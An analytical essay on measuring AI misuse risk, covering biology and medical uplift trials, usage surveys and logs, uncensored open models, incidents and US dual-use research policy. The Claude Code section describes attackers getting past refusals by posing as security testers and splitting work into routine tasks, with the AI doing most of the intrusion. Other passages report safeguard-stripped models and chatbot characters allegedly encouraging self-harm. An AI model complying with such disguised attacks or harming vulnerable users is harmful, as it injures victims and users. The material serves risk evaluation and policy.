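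The trial recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had no more than two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. The models ran without their usual safety classifiers, so refusals were less likely to explain a poor result. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models beforehand.

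For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks were measuring out tiny volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring a quantity of RNA. The researchers gave the participants goals but no instructions, and the participants had to work out which materials to request. The main measure was how many people completed the three middle tasks, which the researchers called the core sequence. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

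| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Success rate with models ÷ rate without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Cell culture, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (P = 0.059) |
| Cell culture, those who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 (P = 0.025) |
| A typical task, estimated from all five | n/a | n/a | 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

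The models made no significant difference to whether people completed the core sequence. The other results suggest a modest benefit without establishing it. People with models succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of these, a larger share of the group with models had reached the step. But the cell culture result is significant only after leaving out people who missed sessions, and the researchers chose the pooled estimate in the last row after seeing how few people had finished.

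Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with models lost confidence that the models were helping, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped.

The results surprised forecasters too. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a survey, taken before the results were known, of 30 people with strong records in forecasting, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. According to Hong and colleagues, the forecasters predicted success rates on the core sequence of 27% with models and 12% without. They overestimated how well novices would do in general, and expected models to more than double novices' chances of success.

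### How small an effect 153 people could detect

A trial's statistical power is the chance that it will detect a real effect. Hong and colleagues aimed for 90% power, assuming that 18.8% of people would complete the core sequence without models and 40.4% with them. In both groups, far fewer people succeeded than expected, so the trial was much less sensitive than planned.

A short calculation gives a sense of how much less. Suppose two groups of n₁ and n₂ people have true success rates p₁ and p₂. The smallest difference that researchers would detect four times out of five is roughly

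2.49 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

The 2.49 is the sum of 1.645, for a one-sided test at the 5% level like the one in this trial, and 0.84, for 80% power. The internet group's success rate was 6.6%. Trying 20% for the other group gives

2.49 × √( 0.066 × 0.934/76 + 0.20 × 0.80/77 ) ≈ 0.134

Adding 13.4 percentage points to 6.6% gives 20%, so the guess was right. The models would have had to triple the success rate for the researchers to have a good chance of detecting the effect. Hong and colleagues report similar figures, with a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. By the formula above, detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% with 80% power would take about 250 people in each group.

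The main result is therefore good evidence against the very large effect that the researchers had planned for, but weak evidence against a doubling. Its confidence interval runs from a three-quarters cut in the success rate to a 2.6-fold rise. Whether a doubling would matter depends on how many people try. A rise from 7% to 13% would add less than one success on average if ten novices attempted something like this with bad intentions, and about 66 if a thousand did, though real attempts would also face obstacles that the trial left out, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

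### Clumsy hands or bad advice

One reading of the trial supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that the hard steps in making a weapon lie outside the model. The novices may have lacked what biologists call "tacit knowledge", which is skill that people learn by practice and can't easily put into words, such as recognising healthy cells by eye. If that lack stopped them, better models might not help them much.

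*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports a reanalysis by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND that weakens this reading. The reanalysis used chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to examine the DNA assembly task. Before starting the lab work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a list, which takes only a computer. Sixty participants with models requested materials, and Hong and colleagues had recorded 56 of them as having chosen correctly. Only 12 produced the right result, so most seemed to have failed at the lab work.

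But many of the 56 had requested the right pieces along with others, and then used the wrong ones. In their final attempts, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination and another four used the wrong assembly method. That leaves 29 people who could have succeeded, of whom 12 did, or 41%. Counting all 56 would have put the success rate at the bench at 21%. The higher figure may be too high an estimate for everyone, since people who planned the step correctly may also have been better at the lab work.

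Some failures that looked like a lack of manual skill were therefore caused by the models' bad advice. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, the mid-2025 models made several consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and were much worse at answering poorly written questions. The models had done well on the benchmark questions, which experts had written in technical language. A test that posed this choice of DNA pieces in the words of a confused beginner might have exposed the weakness without an eight-week laboratory trial. It still couldn't have measured how many people would fail in the laboratory for other reasons.

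### Medical advice for the public

The Oxford-led trial on medical advice was much closer to ordinary use. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Nature Medicine, February 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024. Each participant read an invented case, such as a student with a sudden severe headache, and imagined having those symptoms at home. They had to choose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had in mind.

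Three groups each got help from one model, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. Three doctors wrote the ten cases and agreed on the right course of action for each, and four other doctors listed the relevant conditions.

When the researchers gave the models the full cases directly, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition no more than 34.5% of the time and chose the right course of action no more than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the people using the models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13).

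The transcripts show how a model that knew the answer could fail to get it across.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full case | Named one in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

The conversations accounted for an average loss of about 26 percentage points. People often didn't know which symptoms mattered. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message contained only part of the necessary information, and the person added more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Models also made mistakes with the information they had. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

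Accuracy fell by at least another 31 points between the conversation and the final answer, whichever model people used. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Participants then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were barely better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

Exam scores did not predict this. On questions from a medical exam benchmark about the same conditions, some models scored above 80% on topics where fewer than 20% of their users got the case right. When the researchers replaced the participants with another language model that played the patient, the results were also misleading. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and how well they did on a case was unrelated to how well real people did.

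For someone with a real illness, choosing the right course of action matters more than naming the condition, and participants who used the models did not choose detectably worse than those who used a search engine. The participants also had no real symptoms to describe, and the models are now two years old. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but think it is unclear whether their users will do better.

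Health chatbots are made to give medical advice, so an evaluator who chose risks by intended use would have listed this risk. Testing only the chatbot's answers would still have missed most of the problem. Likewise, the household goods shop can check its assistant against old queries with known answers and never learn that customers give it the wrong order number or misread its answers about returns.

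### Large gains on a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found much larger uplift on biology problems that people could solve entirely on a computer. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, sometimes with models and sometimes without. Another 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds worked for up to 13 hours on longer problems that needed programming.

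Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. That comparison somewhat favors the novices, who had ample time, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not use models. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting information that could be relevant to misuse.

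In Zhang and colleagues' study, the models often scored higher alone than novices did with the models' help. As in the medical study, testing only the models would therefore have overstated what these users could do. Unlike the users in the medical study, though, the novices still made a large gain with the models' help.

People in both biology trials used models of the same generation, including o3 and Claude Opus 4. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the two trials, suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. The results fit that suggestion, but the trials also measured different things, and a fourfold gain in correct answers does not imply a fourfold gain in finished experiments. To judge whether test scores exaggerate a risk, an evaluator therefore needs to know how much of the harmful task is done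 on a computer. Hacking is done almost entirely on a computer, so the laboratory trial gives little reason to worry less about models that can attack networks.

### Later models, skilled users and automated laboratories

An uplift trial can show that a capability test overstated a risk for one kind of user working with the models available at the time. Applying that finding to other users or later models requires more evidence, much of which doesn't exist yet.

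Models change faster than researchers can run trials. Righetti writes that four new frontier models came out during the laboratory trial, which cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. He proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests are reliable, but only for releases that a developer can at least partly reverse.

Nobody appears to have published a full laboratory trial of 2026 models. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a virus with help from either the company's Beam model or Kimi K3. Plans made with Beam scored lower, but the difference was not statistically significant and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. The trial compared Beam with another model, so it is evidence about Beam's marginal risk rather than about how much help either model gives.

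Better evidence that newer models help people more comes from another field. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study by METR, randomly assigned people to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 to make a program for fine-tuning models run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight. This 1.8-times speed-up on one programming task can't be carried over to biology, but it is a reason not to treat results from mid-2025 as current.

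Trials with novices also don't measure how much a model helps skilled users. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can ask precise questions and recognise a wrong answer, which novices often can't. According to the review of the two biology trials, people with some university training in biology will probably also gain more than complete beginners. If so, a trial could find no effect for novices even though the model substantially helps the people most able to do harm. But experts need less help to begin with, so their uplift could be smaller, and only a trial with experts would settle the question. Righetti expects such trials to be much harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success at original research is harder to define.

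An attacker might also avoid the bench work altogether by leaving it to AI agents, which already work without a human operator in hacking tests. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into molecular biology experiments and run the equipment. People built the laboratory, prepared its chemicals and stepped in when equipment failed. The demonstrations involved only DNA and related molecules, and Turner notes that they don't show that a novice could do dangerous work there. But a person who can send requests to such a laboratory needs much less of the manual skill that the Boston novices lacked, so the novices' trial can't be used to estimate what that person could achieve.

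## Records of real use: surveys, usage logs and incident reports

Researchers choose the tasks in a trial, so to learn what people choose to do with a model, they can survey users, analyse the messages that companies keep, or study reported incidents. These records show that most people use chatbots for ordinary purposes that any developer would expect. A minority use them for things the developer didn't design them for, and the products are so popular that a small minority can mean millions of people. The records provide much less evidence about how often these unintended uses cause harm.

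### Young people asking chatbots for mental health advice

In November 2025, RAND asked a nationally representative US sample of 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 whether they had used AI chatbots for advice or help when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026), published in JAMA Pediatrics, reports that 19.2% had, an estimated 8.2 million people nationwide. About as many, 19.8%, reported counselling from a mental health professional. RAND's announcement of the study, *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026), gives a figure of 13.1% for such chatbot use in a similar survey a year earlier.

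With a sample this size, the 19.2% has a margin of error of about ±2.4 percentage points, which the survey's weighting widens a little. The six-point rise is therefore probably real, provided the earlier survey was about as large.

Among those who had asked a chatbot for advice, 43% did so at least monthly and 63% had told nobody. A developer therefore can't count on parents, teachers or doctors to report bad advice, as most of them don't know the young person asked for it. About 92% of these users called the advice somewhat or very helpful, but RAND notes that this may reflect chatbots' tendency to flatter people more than the quality of the advice. Young people who had recently discussed their mental health with a doctor had 1.89 times the odds of having asked a chatbot. Many users may have been using a chatbot alongside professional help, or people with more serious problems may have sought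 help from more sources.

The survey grouped ChatGPT, Gemini, Character.AI and Meta AI together, so it can't separate general assistants from products built for emotional support. The Jed Foundation's *Youth Mental Health in the AI Era* (2026) describes a survey that does distinguish them. The foundation worked with Surgo Health, a health data company, to survey more than 1,300 people aged 13 to 24. Among those who reported mental health struggles, 12% had used generative AI for support. In *AI Can Be A Bridge To Care*, MacPhee and Sgaier, who head the two organisations, add that 69% of these users turned to tools not designed for that purpose.

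That 69% comes from fewer than 156 people, because the group is 12% of those who reported struggles, and not all 1,300 respondents did. The margin of error is therefore wider than about seven points either way, though a majority still seems likely.

The two surveys also differ on how users felt about the advice. Half of the users in the Jed Foundation's survey felt neutral or negative about the support they got, and a third wished they hadn't sought it from AI. These users may have been less happy because they had harder problems. They were already struggling, whereas RAND asked about help with everyday feelings such as anger and stress. About a third of the Jed Foundation's group had no other source of support, and 65% said they turned to AI because they had nobody they trusted to confide in. In MindSite News' *1 in 8 Youth Turn to AI for Mental Health* (2026), Surgo's Hannah Kemp points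 out that the young people who find it hardest to get care are relying on a tool that is easy to reach but may not have been designed for the purpose.

Heavy unintended use is not necessarily harmful, and neither survey measured whether anyone's health got better or worse. A teenager with nobody to talk to might be better off with a chatbot than with nothing. The surveys do show that a test plan for a general assistant should include conversations with distressed young people, even if the product's description doesn't mention them. They also make such use foreseeable, so evaluators who decide what to test based on how a product will be used no longer have a good reason to leave it out.

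### What OpenAI's logs contain

Companies that host models can study users' messages directly instead of relying on what users remember or admit. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) sorted messages from ChatGPT's consumer plans by topic. Most of the team worked at OpenAI, and the Harvard economist David Deming joined them. According to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, the study drew on 1.5 million conversations, at a time when ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users.

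An AI model assigned each message to one of 24 topics, using up to ten earlier messages from the same conversation as context, and no researcher read the messages. The team checked the model's labels against people's labels on a separate set of conversations. According to a United Nations University article on the study, total traffic is more than 2.5 billion messages a day, which lets readers convert the percentages to message counts.

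| Topic | Share of messages | Messages a day, out of 2.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance, including tutoring and health | 28.3% | About 710 million |
| Writing | 28.1% | About 700 million |
| Seeking information | 21.3% | About 530 million |
| Computer programming | 4.2% | 105 million |
| Relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% | 47.5 million |
| Games and role-play | 0.4% | 10 million |

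The three largest groups account for nearly 80% of messages, and none of them would surprise the people who designed the product. United Nations University uses the 1.9% to dismiss as a myth the idea that AI is becoming people's therapist and companion. As a description of typical use, that is fair. As a guide to what deserves a test, the percentage is misleading, because

0.019 × 2,500,000,000 = 47,500,000 messages a day

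This figure is a count of messages on a topic, not of people in distress. Someone asking how to word an apology to a sister could fall into the category, while someone asking how to stop a panic attack might fall under health and self-care. The classifier also has no data on users after the conversation ends, so it can't detect harm that happens later.

OpenAI has since begun to publish regular statistics under the name Signals. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), updated on 26 October, covers messages up to September 2026. It can't be used to update the 1.9% exactly, because the published category "self-expression" merges relationships and personal reflection with small talk and role-play, according to OpenAI's documentation for the first release. But the product has grown a great deal, to more than 1 billion users in August according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). If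 the share is still near 1.9%, the daily number of such messages is probably well above 47.5 million.

The newer data are better for tracking how quickly uses change. Messages involving making or analysing images and other media reached 7.8% of the total after OpenAI released a new image model in April 2026. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) lists health-related documentation among the fastest-growing tasks at work. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that, six months after signing up, users had doubled the number of distinct tasks they had tried.

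OpenAI counted every task a user had ever tried, a total that can never fall, so the doubling is less impressive than it looks. A cumulative count is still useful to an evaluator, because a single attempt at an unlisted use can matter. A list of intended uses written at launch will be out of date within months, and a company that wants to keep scoping by use will have to revise the list from its own logs.

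The logs omit some of the users and uses where risk is likely. OpenAI (2026) excludes users who give an age under 18 and people who opted out of having their data used for training. This removes most people aged 12 to 17, the group RAND surveyed, though some who lied about their age may remain. Signals also excludes business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, where much of the programming now happens.

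The categories describe topics and don't separate honest requests from dishonest ones. Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing email would count as writing, just like a real email about a deadline. OpenAI could produce a table showing how often its filters block a request or its staff close an account, but it chooses what to publish, and Signals is about adoption. The logs therefore show that most use is ordinary, but not how harmful the exceptions are.

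### Counting people and counting messages

The RAND and OpenAI figures can both be right, because RAND's survey figure is based on a count of people and OpenAI's log figure on a count of messages. Read without that distinction, the first could suggest that emotional support is a major use of chatbots, and the second that it is a trivial one.

Suppose 100 people each send a chatbot 50 messages a week, and 20 of them devote five of their 50 to their feelings. A survey would find that 20% of people use the chatbot for emotional support. A log would contain 100 such messages out of 5,000, or 2%. When everyone sends the same number of messages,

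share of messages = share of people × average share of their messages on the topic

RAND's 19.2% and OpenAI's 1.9% are compatible if the users in question spend about a tenth of their messages on the topic, which is believable. The comparison can't establish more than that, because RAND asked young Americans whether they had ever sought such help from any chatbot, while OpenAI classified current messages from one product's users around the world.

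Whether an evaluator should count messages or people depends on the harm. Messages are the natural unit when each bad answer does a little damage on its own, as when an assistant misstates a returns policy. For damage to mental health, the number of people affected is more informative, because the damage builds up within a person, perhaps over hundreds of messages that look harmless one at a time. A company can get that number from its logs by grouping messages by account. *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that OpenAI did this in October 2025 for a single week. ChatGPT had more than 800 million users, so 0.15% is at least 1.2 million people.

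An evaluator who picked 1,000 users at random would expect to find one or two of these 1.2 million people in a given week, and could easily find none. OpenAI had looked for them specifically, and it reported at the same time that it had raised the accuracy of GPT-5's responses in such crises to 91%. That score comes from OpenAI's own tests, so it doesn't mean that 9% of the 1.2 million got a bad answer. OpenAI used records of real use to add a risk to its test plan after release, which it could do because it hosts the model and can read the traffic.

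### Models whose users leave no logs

Nobody has comparable records for open-weight models, which people run on their own machines. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, a study of how criminals use such models, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) looked at supply instead. They tried to count the "uncensored" models on Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing models. They call a model uncensored if it lacks proper safeguards against producing harmful content, often because someone has changed its weights to remove its refusals.

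Hugging Face hosted about 700,000 language models in mid-2024, and each takes at least ten minutes to install, so the researchers could not test them all. Instead, they used the descriptions that accompany the models. Many are incomplete, but they often list the model's parent and its fine-tuning data. A model probably has no safeguards if its parent has none and it was fine-tuned on harmful answers.

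The team turned this idea into a procedure:

1. They searched Hugging Face for terms such as "uncensored" and for the names of popular open models, and added models from a directory and from suspicious applications. This gave 17,104 models and 1,309 associated datasets.
2. They linked these in a graph, in which each connection records that someone made one model or dataset from another by fine-tuning, merging, compressing or copying.
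3. They labelled 1,218 models as uncensored, 1,218 as safeguarded and 171 datasets by type, based on their descriptions.
4. They trained a neural network on the labelled examples to classify the rest, using each item's description and those of its neighbours in the graph.

The network classified 11,598 models as uncensored. To check the result, the researchers tested 84 of these and 22 of the safeguarded models on 55 harmful requests. The uncensored models answered 69% of the requests without refusing, compared with 23% for the safeguarded models, and the researchers judged all 84 to be uncensored. The number of new uncensored models each month rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. Hugging Face had marked only about 17% of the uncensored models as unsuitable for general audiences.

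The total is about 68% of the models examined, but the researchers had searched for models of this kind, so the percentage is not an estimate for open models in general. The total also includes ordinary base models, which developers release before any safety training and which many researchers and companies use for legitimate work. The most downloaded model on the list, Mistral-7B-v0.1, is a base model with almost 20 million downloads. Download counts don't show what anyone did with a model, and one person or program can download the same model many times.

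Lin and colleagues' smaller counts are better evidence of actual use. They searched directories of AI tools and traced 52 web applications to uncensored open models. They also found 229 open-source applications on GitHub and 32 listings on three underground forums. Many of the applications offered uncensored chat or sexual role-play, which in some cases involved children. Others offered help with hacking or writing malicious code. Experienced forum users taught newcomers to build their own cheap versions of commercial criminal tools. At least a quarter of the models behind the web applications were running in breach of their licences, so licences that limit a model to approved purposes evidently don't always prevent other uses.

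None of this measures damage, since a forum listing may be a scam aimed at other criminals and the malicious code may not work. The study does show that people repurpose downloaded models for crime routinely enough to have a market, and that the original developer would learn about it only from outsiders.

### Four incidents

An incident report describes a harm or a near miss in much more detail than a survey or log can, but it doesn't show how common the harm is. If a company finds one espionage campaign, an evaluator still doesn't know how many campaigns there were, or how many people used the same product honestly. Twice as many reports the next year could mean twice as much misuse, or the same amount of misuse and better detection. Incident reports are most useful for checking a test plan against a failure that really happened.

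| Product | Intended use | Actual use | Would a test plan based on intended use have caught the problem? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | Entertainment through chats with invented characters | Teenagers confiding in characters, some of which posed as therapists | Yes, if it covered teenagers and long conversations |
| Claude Code | Writing and repairing software | Breaking into organisations' networks | Probably not |
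| ChatGPT | General help, including writing | Forged documents and articles by fake journalists | Probably not |
| Waymo's cars | Driving passengers on public roads | The same | Yes, in principle |

### Teenagers on Character.AI

In January 2026, Kentucky sued Character.AI, a company that lets people create chatbot characters and talk to them. Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) describes a product with more than 20 million monthly users that the company marketed as harmless interactive entertainment. The state alleges that the characters encouraged suicide and self-injury and exposed minors to sexual content. It also alleges that characters calling themselves psychologists, therapists and doctors gave children mental health advice, and that the company had no effective way to check users' ages. These are allegations in a lawsuit, as are the claims of several families that their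 children killed or harmed themselves after using the product.

In October 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the company would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November, limit them to two hours a day until then, and introduce a new system for checking ages. SiliconANGLE (2025) put minors at about 10% of the company's 20 million users, or about 2 million people. Kentucky alleges in its complaint that children could still get in with a false date of birth.

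A year later, Character.AI filed for bankruptcy. Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026) links the filing to the wave of claims, and CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) quotes the chief executive blaming "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". But Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company, with more than $50 million in debt, blamed high development costs. The filing adds little to the evidence of harm, because a company can go bankrupt without having hurt anyone. In December 2026, Character.AI announced that a buyer had won the platform at auction, subject to court approval. It said the service would keep running and that under-18s' accounts would not be transferred.

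A plan that took "interactive entertainment" literally would have tested whether the characters were amusing and stayed in role. A good plan based on use starts with a list of users and settings, which here should have included teenagers alone in their bedrooms at night, especially since some of the characters came from children's television. The evaluator would then have needed to simulate weeks of conversation, because a test of single replies could miss a character that slowly draws a lonely child away from other people. Testing for cyberattack and biological weapons risks would have found nothing, so scoping by use was the better method in this case, provided the evaluator listed the users and settings honestly.

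The Kentucky Attorney General quotes a 2023 podcast in which the company's co-founder Noam Shazeer described a looser approach, which was to put something out and "let people use it however they want". A company that releases a product this way has no limited set of intended uses to test against.

### Espionage through a coding agent

Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, reads a project's files, writes code and runs commands. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in only at a few important decisions.

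The attackers got around Claude's refusals by falsely telling it that it was running defensive tests for a security firm, and by dividing the operation into small tasks that looked routine. Professional security testers send many of the same requests every day. Claude also made mistakes, and some of the login details it listed as obtained didn't work.

An evaluator who tested Claude Code as a programming tool would have found it good at reading unfamiliar systems, writing scripts and working through a long job, and would have counted these abilities as strengths. Testing for foreseeable misuse as well would have helped only a little, because Claude Code would probably have refused a blunt request for an attack and the evaluator would have recorded that the safeguard worked. Lei and colleagues had found that lightly disguising a request was enough to get many models to violate their instructions,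 and these attackers disguised their requests thoroughly.

A capability test would have started with the attack and measured whether the model could carry it out with good scaffolding. AISI runs such tests on simulated networks. They can show that this kind of attack is possible, but not that one is under way. Anthropic discovered the campaign by monitoring accounts, then banned the accounts and notified the victims. If the attackers had run an open-weight model on their own machines, no company would have been monitoring their use.

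Anthropic is also the main source for this incident. It held the logs and decided which details to publish. Because it sells the product, it had some reason to stress its own vigilance and to say less about an embarrassing incident. Outsiders can't easily check the 80 to 90% figure. The report is strong evidence that the misuse happened, but weaker evidence of how much the model contributed compared with existing hacking tools.

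### Influence operations with ChatGPT

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (The Record, October 2026) describes how each campaign combined ChatGPT with older methods. The Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America, apparently staffed by local people who didn't know whom they were working for, and used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. Some of the claims spread far enough for officials to deny them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names. The operators' AI-written comments on social media seem to have attracted little attention.

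The operators used ChatGPT for something close to its intended purpose. Writing makes up more than a quarter of its messages, and an article with an invented author reads the same as one with a real author. These articles would have scored well on a test of writing quality. Asking the model for propaganda outright might not have revealed this use either, because the operators had no need to describe their work that way.

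Scoping by capability would have added less here than it did for Claude Code. People already know that language models can write plausible articles, so a test confirming this would not have changed the release decision. The deception depended on the false names, the front organisation and the outlets that accepted the articles, all of which lay outside the model. The case fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument for putting defences outside the model.

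OpenAI's figures measure how much the operators produced but give only rough signs of its effect. An official denial proves that officials noticed a claim, but it is little evidence of how many people believed it. The report also covers only the campaigns that OpenAI caught and chose to describe, so more careful operators, or ones using a downloaded model, would not appear in it.

### Driverless cars in a construction zone

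Waymo's robotaxis, by contrast, were doing the job they were built for. California barred them from freeways on 11 November 2026, after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, November 2026). Waymo said there had been no collisions or injuries. It paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, and continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

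The cars were being used for their intended purpose in their intended setting. Roadworks and police officers directing traffic are normal on a freeway, so any reasonable list of conditions would include them. The cars' software can do very little besides drive, so an evaluator who asks what a stranger might do with it will find few surprises. The remedy is to test the intended use more thoroughly, with more kinds of closure and more ways for an officer to block a lane.

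Of the four cases, only Waymo's has a known total amount of use to compare incidents against. In an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Waymo did the analysis itself, but an outsider could at least count the miles driven and the injuries. Nobody can give an equivalent rate for Claude Code, such as break-ins per million tasks.

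Even a rate with a good denominator measures only the harm someone chose to count. The freeway incidents injured nobody, so they would not have worsened the crash rate even if they had happened during the period of the analysis, but California considered them serious enough for a ban. Waymo could respond within days because it operates every car and can keep the whole fleet off the freeways until it has a remedy, though finding the remedy can take longer. By 30 November the company had issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Carscoops, November 2026).

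## Dual-use research in biology: oversight by list and by outcome

Incident reports come too late if the incident is a pandemic. Governments that fund research on dangerous microbes have therefore had to decide in advance which experiments need extra review. They couldn't decide based on the purpose of the research, because almost everyone who does such work means well. The United States relied for years on a list of dangerous agents, which it replaced in July 2026 with a set of dangerous outcomes.

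### Good intentions and dangerous results

In 2001, Australian scientists modified mousepox, a mouse virus related to smallpox, while trying to make a contraceptive vaccine to control wild mice. A review based on the project's purpose would have treated it as pest control, but the modified virus was far deadlier than the original. It killed mice that were genetically resistant to mousepox and 60% of those that had been vaccinated, according to *Improved understanding of biorisk for research involving microbial modification using annotated sequences* (Godbold, Hewitt and colleagues, 2023). The scientists called the result a complete surprise, though critics later argued that earlier studies had predicted it.

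*A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2015) lists other well-meant studies from the same years that caused alarm. One team made poliovirus from its genetic sequence, another reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus, and a third modelled how an attacker could contaminate the milk supply with botulinum toxin. These are examples of dual-use research, legitimate research whose results could also be used to do harm.

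That definition is too broad to use as a rule. Imperiale and Casadevall point out that a kitchen knife can be used for murder, and most of biology is dual-use in the same sense. Regulators needed a narrower category, which they named "dual-use research of concern", and they have argued about its boundary since.

### The Fink report and the first list

The first attempt to define which research needed oversight was a list of experiments. In 2004, the US National Research Council published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, usually called the Fink report after the committee's chairman, the geneticist Gerald Fink. It described the "dual use dilemma" and named seven kinds of experiment that deserved review, such as making a vaccine ineffective or a pathogen easier to transmit. The federal National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity adapted the list in 2007, but few scientists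 outside the specialty took much interest.

That changed in late 2011, when two teams submitted papers on H5N1 bird flu. The virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread between people. The teams had made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for humans. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) recounts how the advisory board first recommended withholding some details, then reversed itself in March 2012. It backed full publication of one revised paper unanimously and of the other by 12 votes to 6. The dispute also revealed that the country had no general policy for deciding whether anyone should do such work.

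The government issued one that same month. The 2012 policy required federal agencies to review research they funded if it involved any of 15 listed agents and toxins and was "reasonably anticipated" to produce any of seven outcomes. In plain words, the outcomes were:

1. making the agent more harmful
2. disrupting immunity to it, or the effect of a vaccine
3. making it resist treatment or evade detection
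4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
5. changing which hosts or tissues it infects
6. making a host population more susceptible to it
7. creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

A project had to match both lists. The bird flu studies would have qualified, but of the earlier studies, only the one on the 1918 influenza virus would have. Mousepox and poliovirus were not on the list of agents. Botulinum toxin was, but the milk study was a calculation, and the policy applied only to work with the agents themselves. The Fink report's list of experiments was not limited to particular agents, so adding a list of agents made the policy narrower than the report's list.

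The government knew this when it extended the policy to research institutions in 2014. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) had asked the public whether to widen the scope. OSTP's *Notice Response to Comments and Notice of Final Action* (2014) records that 11 of the 18 comments on the question favoured the proposed scope or a narrower one. Eight warned that widening it would harm research. One commenter suggested dropping the list of agents and reviewing any project with one of the seven outcomes, which is close to what the government did 12 years later. OSTP kept the list because the reviews would be new to many institutions and it wanted a well-defined subset of research. Institutions that received no federal money for life sciences were exempt.

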